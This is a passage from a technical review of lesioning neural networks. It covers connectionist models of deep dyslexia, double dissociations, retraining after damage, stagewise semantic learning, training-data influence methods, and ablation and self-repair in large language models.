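According to *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, healthy people also make both kinds of error when they try to recognise blurred or otherwise degraded words, and so does an intact network given degraded input. This supports the explanation, since poor input should move the starting point just as a lesion near the letters does.

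### Which parts of the design mattered

Hinton and Shallice had made many choices for convenience, and any of them might have caused the result. Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the original network and trained five others on the same 40 words. One had no direct connections among the meaning units. Another had far fewer units but every possible connection between layers. In a third, the clean-up loop acted on the intermediate units instead of the meaning units. The last two sent signals from the meaning units back to the intermediate units, one with separate clean-up units and one without. Plaut and Shallice also trained these five on slightly corrupted letters, to strengthen the attractors, and made 20 lesions at each of nine severities.

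All six networks showed the mixture, except at a few sites that produced hardly any errors. The figures below show each kind of error as a percentage of all errors for the network without direct connections among its meaning units.

| Damaged connections | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 46.7 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Intermediate units to meanings | 29.8 | 16.8 | 36.5 | 16.8 |
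| Clean-up units to meanings | 0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 14.3 |
| Random answers | 29.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 52.2 |

In the second row, the share of visual errors is the same as for random answers, but the ratio of visual to unrelated errors is 1.8, compared with 0.6 by chance. The third row has no purely visual errors, but it covers only about 14 errors in 4,800 attempts, too few to show that such errors cannot occur there.

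Another 1991 finding proved less general. Hinton and Shallice had found more mixed errors than separate visual and semantic influences would produce, but Plaut and Shallice found this excess only in the rebuilt version of the original network and in networks whose intermediate units helped to form the attractors.

The attractors did seem to matter. In the network whose clean-up loop acted on the intermediate units, there was no attractor between the last set of connections and the output. After Plaut and Shallice removed 30% of those connections, the network read 14% of the words correctly and gave no answer for the rest. Without a later attractor to complete it, a corrupted pattern does not become a word. This also explains why stronger attractors increase both correct answers and wrong words. After the same amount of damage near the letters, the small, fully connected network was right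 38% of the time and gave a wrong word 31.5% of the time, compared with 22% and 12% for the network in the table.

Plaut and Shallice also replaced the scoring rule with a second network that turns meanings into sounds, and retrained the system with a different learning procedure. Neither change removed the mixture of errors. Adding the second network also made it possible to explain a stranger kind of error, such as a patient reading "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". A single lesion to the first network could make it produce a meaning close to that of a similar-looking word, and the intact second network then turned that meaning into a related word.

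However, the match with patients is limited. After most lesions, the network produced far fewer wrong words than people with deep dyslexia do, perhaps because it had only 40 words to choose from.

### Concrete and abstract words

All of Hinton and Shallice's words were concrete. Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that reads 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role" or "coat" and "cost". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7. This difference was an assumption, with some support from earlier research in which people could more easily make statements about words they found easy to picture.

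Lesions between the letters and the meanings made the network worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, as most deep dyslexics are. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Severe damage to the clean-up loop had the opposite effect, which matched a single unusual patient, CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. He could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree".

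The explanation again involves the clean-up loop. The loop can use a concrete word's many features to restore its meaning from a poor first version. An abstract word has fewer features, so it depends more on the direct route from the letters producing the right pattern. Damage to the direct route therefore harms abstract words most, while damage to the loop harms concrete words most.

### Does a double dissociation reveal separate modules?

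Neurologists call it a double dissociation when one patient does well on task 1 and badly on task 2, and another does the reverse. The first patient alone would prove little, since task 2 might just be harder. The second patient rules out that explanation, and researchers usually infer that each task has its own module, a separate part of the mind that an injury can destroy while leaving the other module intact. The classic example is Broca's patients, who lost speech, and Wernicke's, who lost comprehension. In reading, the patient KT read every regular and invented word but only 47% of irregular ones, while WB read 90% of real words and no invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that the mind has one module for spelling rules and another for whole words.

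Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used the concrete and abstract words as a counterexample to the usual inference that two such kinds of lesion reveal one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. The network has neither module, since it processes every word with both the direct route and the clean-up loop, and the two kinds of word differ only in how much they depend on each.

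John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), defends a narrower version of the inference. He argues that the two routes are different parts of the network doing different work, so a double dissociation reveals a real division, and the dispute is largely about whether to call the parts modules. He also describes experiments with Nick Chater on networks that spread everything they learn over one large set of hidden units. Damaging these networks produced dissociations in only one direction. The items learned first and best, because they were frequent or followed a regular pattern, were the last to be lost. Apparent double dissociations appeared in small networks, where losing one unit can change an answer, but disappeared as the networks grew. Plaut's example also calls for caution, since its layers of intermediate and clean-up units had only 10 units each.

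Bullinaria nevertheless produced a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units and no separate routes. He trained it on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, presenting each irregular item about 30 times as often as each regular one. Light damage mostly destroyed regular items, while heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. He could create two "patients" with opposite losses by choosing the amount of damage and removing units in one case and connections in the other. The balance has to be just right, but it isn't wholly artificial, because irregular words in real languages tend to be the more frequent ones.

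Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route in which the apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve of results. Neurologists are most likely to publish their most striking cases, so a few patients with opposite impairments could come from the ends of a similar curve. Researchers can guard against this in a network by repeating a lesion many times and reporting every result, and the same precaution applies to lesions of language models.

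The direction of a dissociation can also depend on the training data. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, re-examined a network that names animals and man-made objects. In the original work, cutting connections had impaired naming about equally for both categories, while adding noise to the weights had impaired it more for animals. The network's designers suggested that the two kinds of damage corresponded to two brain diseases. Guest and colleagues trained the same network on a word set from an earlier study by the same group and found that cutting connections now impaired naming more for man-made objects. They traced the difference to how many features each kind of item had in the training set and how often those features occurred together. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the training data for evidence about the network's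 structure.

A double dissociation can still be useful evidence of separate modules, but it isn't proof. Unequal reliance on shared parts, differences in frequency, and chance are other possible explanations that have to be weighed. Chater similarly argues that each case must be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence, and that there is no general rule for inferring the structure of the mind from double dissociations.

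### Retraining the damaged network

A lesion alone doesn't show how much of a network's knowledge is left in the remaining weights. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, studied this by retraining a version of Hinton and Shallice's network after damage. He cut either 50% of the connections from the clean-up units to the meanings or 30% of those from the letters to the intermediate units. After either lesion, the network read about 20% of the words correctly. He then retrained it on 20 of the 40 words and also tested it on the other 20, with the sets chosen so that their scores were equal before retraining. He averaged the results over 20 lesions for each lesion site.

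| | Damage near the meanings | Damage near the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Passes needed to exceed 90% on retrained words | under 20 | over 40 |
| Gain on the other words, as a share of the gain on retrained words | 61% | none |

After damage near the units that represent meaning, the network's score on words it had not practised rose from 20% to 68%. When Plaut retrained it on all 40 words, it recovered completely within 50 passes. Hinton and Shallice's original training had taken about 1,000 passes, although it required more exact outputs. This speed suggests that the surviving weights still held much of what the network had learned. The same reasoning applies when researchers withhold a skill from a language model and then measure how quickly the model learns it.

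Retraining the damaged network on "dog" can help it read "cat", even though spelling has little to do with meaning. Plaut's explanation is that the clean-up connections correct similar meanings in similar ways, so weight changes that help one animal tend to help the others. The connections from the letters, however, have to separate words that look alike but mean different things, and a change that helps "cat" may do nothing for "cot" or make it worse. When the damage was to the connections between the intermediate units and the meanings, the benefit to words left out of retraining fell between these two cases, at 24% of the gain for the retrained words.

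Patients vary in a similar way. After a head injury, a man known as EE had trouble getting from written words to their meanings. He misread 54 common words in one test, and his therapists taught him half of them using cards with memory aids for the meanings. His score rose from 44% to 100% on those words and from 44% to 85% on the rest. His scores were stable before and after the therapy, so natural recovery doesn't explain the improvement. Other patients have learned the words they practised without improving on the rest. Plaut's simulations suggest that their damage may be closer to the letters and EE's closer to the meanings. To test this, researchers would need to locate the damage without relying on the pattern of recovery.

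Plaut also asked which words a therapist should choose. He made up 100 words with 50 features of meaning. Half were close to a common prototype, as a robin is to the usual idea of a bird, and half were much further from it. After damage between the intermediate units and the meanings, retraining on the unusual words helped the unpractised words more than retraining on the typical ones did. Retraining on typical words made the network worse at the unusual words it had not practised. Plaut's explanation is that the average of many scattered examples lies near the centre of the category, while typical examples give little information about its edges. This would favour starting therapy with unusual words, but Plaut had shown the effect only for invented words in a network, and only for one site of damage.

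## Learning categories in stages, and which examples matter when

In Plaut's retraining experiments, some words helped a damaged network more than others. Examples also differ in value when a network is first learning, and the same example can help at one stage and do harm at another. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks that learn facts about plants and animals, because they can work out the whole course of learning mathematically and then check it by retraining.

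### Plants and animals first, then birds and fish

David Rumelhart and Peter Todd designed a network that learns facts about eight living things: a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. One group of input units represents these items and another represents relations such as "is", "can" and "has". Given "canary" and "can", the network should turn on the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The input doesn't show that a canary is more like a robin than like an oak, so the network has to learn this from the properties that canaries and robins share.

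When Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a network of this kind, its hidden units at first responded to all the items in nearly the same way. The patterns for plants and animals separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for the individual items. *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* reports that infants follow a similar order, grouping things into broad categories before they make finer distinctions. Patients with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, tend to lose the fine distinctions first; for example, one patient who copied a picture of a swan from memory gave it four legs.

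Rogers and McClelland, in their *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008), attribute the growth of such knowledge to gradual changes in weights in response to experience. Kemp and Tenenbaum replied in *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008) that models with explicit categories and hierarchies can explain many of the same findings, so a good match with children does not settle which kind of model is right. Mandler, in *Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model* (2008), thought the model handled early concepts well but needed to include what infants pay attention to and the difference between fast and slow learning. The researchers had also coded most of the properties by hand, a limitation Gureckis discussed in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition (2003)*.

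### An equation for the stages

Simulations showed that networks learn broad distinctions first, but did not show why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact answer for a simpler network with two layers of weights. The network is linear, meaning that its units pass on the plain sum of their inputs.

One of their examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly enlarged version, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with the properties that go with it. One contrasts the animals with the plants, mainly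 through moving and having roots. Another contrasts the canary with the salmon, through flying and swimming. The other two cover what all four items share and how the oak differs from the rose.

Each mode has a strength, s, which reflects how much of the table it accounts for. Here the animal–plant mode has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the canary–salmon mode has a strength of 1. Broad contrasts are usually stronger because more items and properties take part in them. If a is the part of a mode's strength that the network has acquired by time t, then

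a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the small value at the start and τ is a unit of time that grows longer as the learning rate falls.

This is an S-shaped curve. The growth rate of a is 2a(s − a)/τ, which is low at the start, when a is close to zero, and at the end, when a is close to s. The factor a appears because the signal passes through two layers, and the correction in each layer depends on the weights in the other, so neither layer can change quickly while both sets of weights are tiny. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly (τ/s) × ln(s/a₀), so doubling the strength nearly halves this time. With a single layer of weights, the rate is (s − a)/τ, and the network learns all modes at about the same pace, without stages.

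The table below follows two modes from a starting value of 0.001. The last column gives the network's output for "the salmon can fly", where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Time, in units of τ | Animal–plant mode learned | Canary–salmon mode learned | "The salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

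The network is halfway through the first mode at 2.15τ and halfway through the second at 3.45τ. In between, its output for whether a salmon can fly rises and falls, although no training example shows a salmon flying. Once learned, the mode for what all four items share adds 0.25 to this output, because one of the four flies. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because the only flyer is an animal. The canary–salmon mode, which the network learns last, subtracts 0.5 and brings the output back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who say that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them. As in Plunkett and Marchman's simulations with a fixed vocabulary, the error comes and goes without any change in the training data.

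Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that a category consists of K items that tend to share L properties, hidden among N items and M properties in all. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns it only if

signal-to-noise ratio × KL / √(NM) > 1

The signal-to-noise ratio is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)), where p is how often a member of the category has one of its properties and q is how often such a match occurs elsewhere by chance. If the ratio is 1 and the dataset has 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, and the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71, so the network learns nothing about the category from its examples.

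### What the linear network leaves out

A second layer changes how a linear network learns but not what it can represent, so the network, like the perceptron, still cannot learn "A or B but not both". The equation assumes tiny starting weights, a low learning rate and inputs that are unrelated to one another. The last assumption suits a network with a separate input unit for each item, but not a language model, since the words in a text are closely related. The evidence that more realistic networks behave in the same way is that plots of the hidden units show the same branching in the linear network and in Rogers and McClelland's network.

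People also learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", sooner than "animal" or "robin", whereas the equation predicts that a network will learn the broadest distinction first if the data have a simple tree structure. Saxe and colleagues answer that the naming studies mostly involve older children. They also show that the middle level can have the strongest modes if its categories differ sharply from one another. The order therefore depends on the statistics of the data, although broad distinctions usually come first.

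### Measuring the influence of one example on another

The strengths of the modes determine when the network learns a distinction, but each mode combines many examples. To find out what a single example contributes, researchers estimate its influence, which is how much giving that example more weight in training would change the network's loss on another. The classical formula for the influence of example i on example j is

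influence = −(slopes of j's loss) · H⁻¹ · (slopes of i's loss)

Both sets of slopes are measured at the end of training, with one slope per weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. A negative result means that training more on example i would lower the loss on example j.

In an invented example, a network has a single weight w and three training examples, with the values 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on each is half the squared distance between w and the value. The total loss is lowest at w = 3, and H is 3. At that point the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 for example 6 and 3 − 1 = 2 for example 1. The influence of example 6 on example 1 is −2 × (1/3) × (−3) = 2, so giving example 6 a tenth more weight in the total loss should raise the loss on example 1 by about 0.2. Retraining with that change moves w to 3.097 and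 raises the loss on example 1 by 0.198.

The formula assumes that training has ended at a single lowest point and that H has an inverse. Neither assumption holds for most neural networks. Many combinations of weights give the same loss, so H has no inverse, and halfway through training the weights are not at a lowest point. Researchers often add a constant to H to make the calculation possible, but the answer then depends partly on the constant.

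Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a version based on covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

influence = −covariance(loss on i, loss on j)

Lee and colleagues start from a checkpoint and take many small training steps with added random noise and a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far. At each step they record the loss on every example. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so training on either example should help with the other. This version needs no inverse of H and works at any checkpoint. It assumes that random movement around a checkpoint shows how real training would respond to different data, and they acknowledge that the theory linking the two is incomplete.

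The same theory predicts that influence peaks during transitions. Suppose the network could be in either of two states, an old one with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p. The covariance then gains a term equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the changes in loss on i and j. If both losses fall by 2, this term is 1.0 when the states are equally likely, but only 0.36 when one has a probability of 0.9. The effect is largest for the examples whose loss changes most between the states, so a peak in influence can also show which examples a transition affects.

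### Why "dog" first helps and then harms "sparrow"

To test these predictions, Lee and colleagues trained a linear network with 50 hidden units for 10,000 passes through a dataset from Saxe's group. The dataset has eight living things and 15 properties. The living things divide into plants and animals, the animals into mammals and birds, and the mammals into dog and cat.

While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" strengthens the animal–plant mode, which lowers the loss on "sparrow" and raises the loss on "pine". Next the network has to separate mammals from birds. Training on "dog" now pulls the output for animals towards the properties of mammals, which are wrong for a sparrow, so its influence on "sparrow" changes from helpful to harmful. "Dog" still helps "cat" during this stage, but harms it later, when the network has to tell the two apart. For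 each pair, the harmful influence was greatest when the hidden patterns for the two items separated.

To check these estimates, Lee and colleagues used leave-one-out retraining, a form of data ablation. They removed one item at a time, retrained the network from scratch, and compared its loss on the other items with the original network's loss throughout training. The results changed sign and peaked in much the same way as the estimates from covariance and from the equations. The published comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because the covariance method has several settings and the comparison uses those that matched retraining best. The correlations changed smoothly across other settings, though, so the match does not depend on one particular choice of settings.

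To separate the early effects of "dog" from its late ones, Lee and colleagues also left it out for only 100 passes instead of the whole of training, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in loss over those passes. Leaving out "dog" raised the loss on "cat" most at around pass 3,000 and lowered it most at around pass 6,000, as the influence estimates had predicted. For "sparrow", the most sensitive period came earlier. The network saw the other seven items as often as before, so less practice on them cannot explain the effect. But the test measured the loss only while "dog" was missing, so it doesn't show whether any difference remained at the end of training. Speck and Shepard's results give reason to doubt that it did.

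### Single tokens in a language model

Retraining takes little compute with eight items, but for language models Lee and colleagues relied mainly on the covariance estimate. They applied it to single tokens in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. They sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and word endings, and averaged the influence between classes at successive checkpoints.

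Very early in training, opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other, perhaps because the model did not yet distinguish them. The influence soon became harmful as the model learned the difference, much as it had for "dog" and "sparrow". Tokens that continue a repeated sequence began to influence one another at about step 128. This influence strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. The rise fits earlier findings about when induction heads, the attention heads that continue such sequences, develop in Pythia models. Lee and colleagues did not retrain Pythia without any of these tokens, so the shift from helpful to harmful influence between brackets remains an estimate.

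They did intervene in a smaller model, with 3 million weights. In each run, they multiplied the loss on repeated sequences by four during one window of 500 steps. All runs used the same seed, so they had the same starting weights and data order. Multiplying the loss in the earliest windows delayed the formation of induction heads or prevented them from forming stably, while multiplying it in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up their formation. This is direct evidence that timing matters, because the same change had opposite effects at different times. However, it is unclear how much the boundaries between harmful and helpful windows would move with a different seed.

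### Following influence through a training run

Both versions of influence describe a network at one moment. A method called MAGIC instead follows the updates made during training. It works backwards through each update from the loss at the end of a run, and calculates how that loss would change if a given block of training text had slightly more or less weight. The answer is exact for very small changes to that run. Removing a block completely is a larger change, and the error can grow over thousands of steps.

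Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested in *MathaMAGICal* whether these scores predict what happens when text is actually removed. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and lines of computer code. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but the test used 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying.

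The method failed on a complete run of the smaller model. The numbers it carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% at every step, and after 30,518 steps 44.7% of the scores had become too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size produced usable numbers, but the scores predicted poorly. When the researchers removed sets of blocks and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was only about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

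Short stretches of training worked much better. For the larger model, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues started from four checkpoints and trained for 100 steps on new text. For each checkpoint, they removed 48 different random sets of blocks, each set containing 1% of the text, and retrained from that checkpoint with the data in the same order.

| Stage | Problems solved at the start, of 200 | Median rank correlation with retraining | Typical effect of removing 1% of blocks, as a share of the loss |
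|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 | 1.1% |

The last column shows how much the scale of measurement matters. From the first stage to the last, the effect of removing text grew as a share of the remaining loss, even though it became 44 times smaller in absolute terms, because the loss itself became about 600 times smaller.

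Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also tried a score that takes less computation, which compares the slopes of the training and test losses at a single checkpoint. Its correlation with retraining was between −0.08 and 0.21, so it could not predict the effect of removing particular blocks. Only retraining revealed this, because the score plausibly ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. The full method also failed when the stretches were too long. In the smaller model, its correlation fell to −0.08 at 400 steps.

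Even an accurate score applies only to the run it came from. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the training procedure, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, so one run can't show that a block is useful in general. The pattern for whole types of text was more stable. Worked examples and single facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, at roughly twice their share of the text or more until the model had largely mastered the skill. Blocks of these types had strong effects, but some helped and others harmed, so the average effect was close to zero.

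A type of text with an average score near zero can still be essential. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues continued training from the checkpoint at which the skill was appearing, but removed one type of arithmetic text, using three seeds for each type. When they removed random text instead, the model solved an average of 148 of the 200 problems. It solved 126 without the single facts and none without the worked examples. Removing the descriptions in words or the code made much less difference. Worked examples were the only type written in the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

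Scores for a short stretch of training also don't measure the effect of earlier training. Among the smaller models, one pretrained on computer code solved 130 problems after a brief arithmetic phase, compared with 26 for one pretrained on web text. The scores from that phase matched retraining almost perfectly in both models, but they could not show this difference.

### Literature early, technical text later

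Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to compare data across a whole run without choosing a test. They measure whether an update brings the weights closer to their final values:

contribution = squared distance to the final weights before the update − squared distance after it

If a model had one weight, now at 4 and due to end at 10, an update to 5 would contribute 36 − 25 = 11, the reduction in squared distance from the final value. An update to 3 would contribute 36 − 49 = −13. For a real model, Nishida and colleagues use saved checkpoints to estimate each text's share of the movement toward the final weights.

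They applied the measure to 18 sets of training runs and model sizes from the Pythia family. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, texts about science and computers were common among the lowest contributors during the first half of training. Later, these texts became less common among the lowest contributors and more common among the highest, while literature became more common among the lowest. Difficult texts contributed most in the middle of training, which doesn't fit the simple idea that a model should progress from easy texts to hard ones.

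The change from literature to technical text did not appear in every case. In the two smallest models, the share of technical text among the lowest contributors rose towards the end instead, and the highest contributors followed no single pattern across the six sizes. Different seeds gave similar results, apart from one run that had gone wrong. When Nishida and colleagues instead scored texts by their estimated effect on the loss for particular subjects, the results varied by subject and did not consistently show the change. Those scores are weak evidence against the finding because they come from comparing slopes at a single checkpoint, a method that predicted the effects of retraining poorly in the arithmetic experiments.

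A more serious problem is that the contribution measure treats the final weights as the goal. Using the weights at step 140,000 instead of step 143,000 hardly changed the ranking of texts, but using those at step 30,000 roughly reversed it, with a correlation of −0.55. Moving towards the final weights also may not improve the model's predictions at the time. Nishida and colleagues repeated three short stretches of training in the smallest model, but only to check their estimates against exact calculations. The correlation between the two was about 0.6 early in training and 0.95 late, so the estimates are least reliable in the period when literature appeared to matter most.

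They did not train any model on a different mixture or order of texts. To find out whether literature is more useful early and technical text later, researchers would have to train models on the same texts in both orders, with several seeds, and compare what the models can do at the end.

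## Damaging parts of large language models

Hinton and Shallice's method also works on language models with billions of weights, but the results are harder to interpret. The experimenter has to choose what the later layers receive in place of the removed component's output, and those layers may make up for part of the loss. A component can therefore look more or less important than it is.

### What to put in place of a disabled component

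The simplest way to disable an attention head is zero ablation, which sets its output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the head's output on a text that closely matches the original, such as the same sentence with different names.

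In an invented example, a model's answer is the sum of the outputs of two components, A and B. On five inputs, A gives 10, 10, 10, 12 and 18, and B gives −4, 4, 0, −4 and 4. The table shows how much the answer changes on average when the experimenter replaces one component's output.

| Replacement | Error without A | Error without B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Output on a random one of the five inputs | 2.9 | 3.8 |
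| Average output | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Best constant | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Zero ablation makes A look almost four times as important as B, while the other three methods make B look more important. A's output never falls below 10, and most of the damage from zeroing it comes from removing this constant 10, which carries no information about the input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does harm. It deletes the component's information about the input, and it may also give the later layers false information, which they call spoofing. A zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training, and a resampled output may make the model treat one input as another. To measure only the harm from deletion, their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of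 the intact model. In the example, that constant is 10 for A. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant in the mixture.

No formula gives the best constant for a real model, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts with the average output and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

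Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They disabled attention heads and feed-forward layers (which process each token separately). For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore came from the misleading values they inserted. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components by importance had a correlation of 0.91 with counterfactual ablation's, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation's. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible reference because it changes little else in the model, but it needs matched pairs of texts, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

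Even the best constant can pass false information to the later layers if every possible output carries information. Optimal ablation also doesn't prevent the rest of the model from compensating for the ablated part.

### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed such compensation, called self-repair, in the same task with names. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy "John" to the output. When researchers disabled all three, several later heads contributed more to the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally lower the name's score. These heads lower it less once the name movers stop promoting the name.

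McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by disabling one attention head at a time in models of several families and sizes. They compared each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the drop in that score after resample ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, and measuring only the drop would underestimate the head's direct effect by more than half.

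Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, and it varied widely from token to token for a single head. Sometimes the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found one mechanism of self-repair that involves no other head. Before a model computes its scores, it rescales the list of numbers for each token to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on what replaces the head's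 output. On the tokens for which one head in a small Pythia model mattered most, the rescaling enlarged the remaining numbers 91% of the time after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation after all, and that it is at work before any damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (single units in a feed-forward layer) carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons step by step, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct answer, and found that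 the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A later neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, which counts against the correct answer. When the experimenter removes the earlier signal by setting λ to 0, the neuron contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the lost signal.

Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. However, they chose these parts because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and they tested mainly one kind of question.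 Their rule may not account for the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text. The rule does give a reason to distrust comparisons between studies that use different methods, because zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the signal and so cause different amounts of compensation.

Because of self-repair, a small effect from disabling a single part is poor evidence that the part is useless. Disabling a head with a good backup may do as little damage as disabling a head that does nothing. The backups are also easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a test with eight known backup heads for the name task. When the experimenters ranked heads by the damage from disabling each one alone, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When they ranked heads by how much more each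 one mattered after the loss of the three name movers, the figure rose to 94%.

### Do damaged language models develop aphasia?

Several groups have asked whether damaging parts of a language model causes something like aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Types of aphasia include Broca's (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's (fluent speech that makes little sense).

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, lesioned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers overwrote experts with random weights, one at a time, to find which mattered most for grammar and which for meaning. Overwriting the 10% that mattered most for grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test from 75% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. They then retrained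 the intact experts on everyday dialogues, much as Plaut had retrained his damaged network, and accuracy rose to 65%. Retraining on examples from the grammar test itself raised it to 99%, far above the original 75%, so the model must have learned something new as well as recovering what it had lost.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. To decide what to damage, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on 313 transcribed samples of Broca's aphasia and another on 63 of Wernicke's. The samples came from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. The researchers ranked the experts in OLMoE, and the feed-forward units in OLMo, by how strongly they took part in this training. They then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%,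 1.5% or 2% in the original models.

They scored the damaged models with the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. This standard clinical test covers spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and combines them into a score out of 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and lesions of the selected parts lowered it more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, lesions linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score more than those linked to Broca's, while in OLMo the two had nearly the same effect at the larger sizes.

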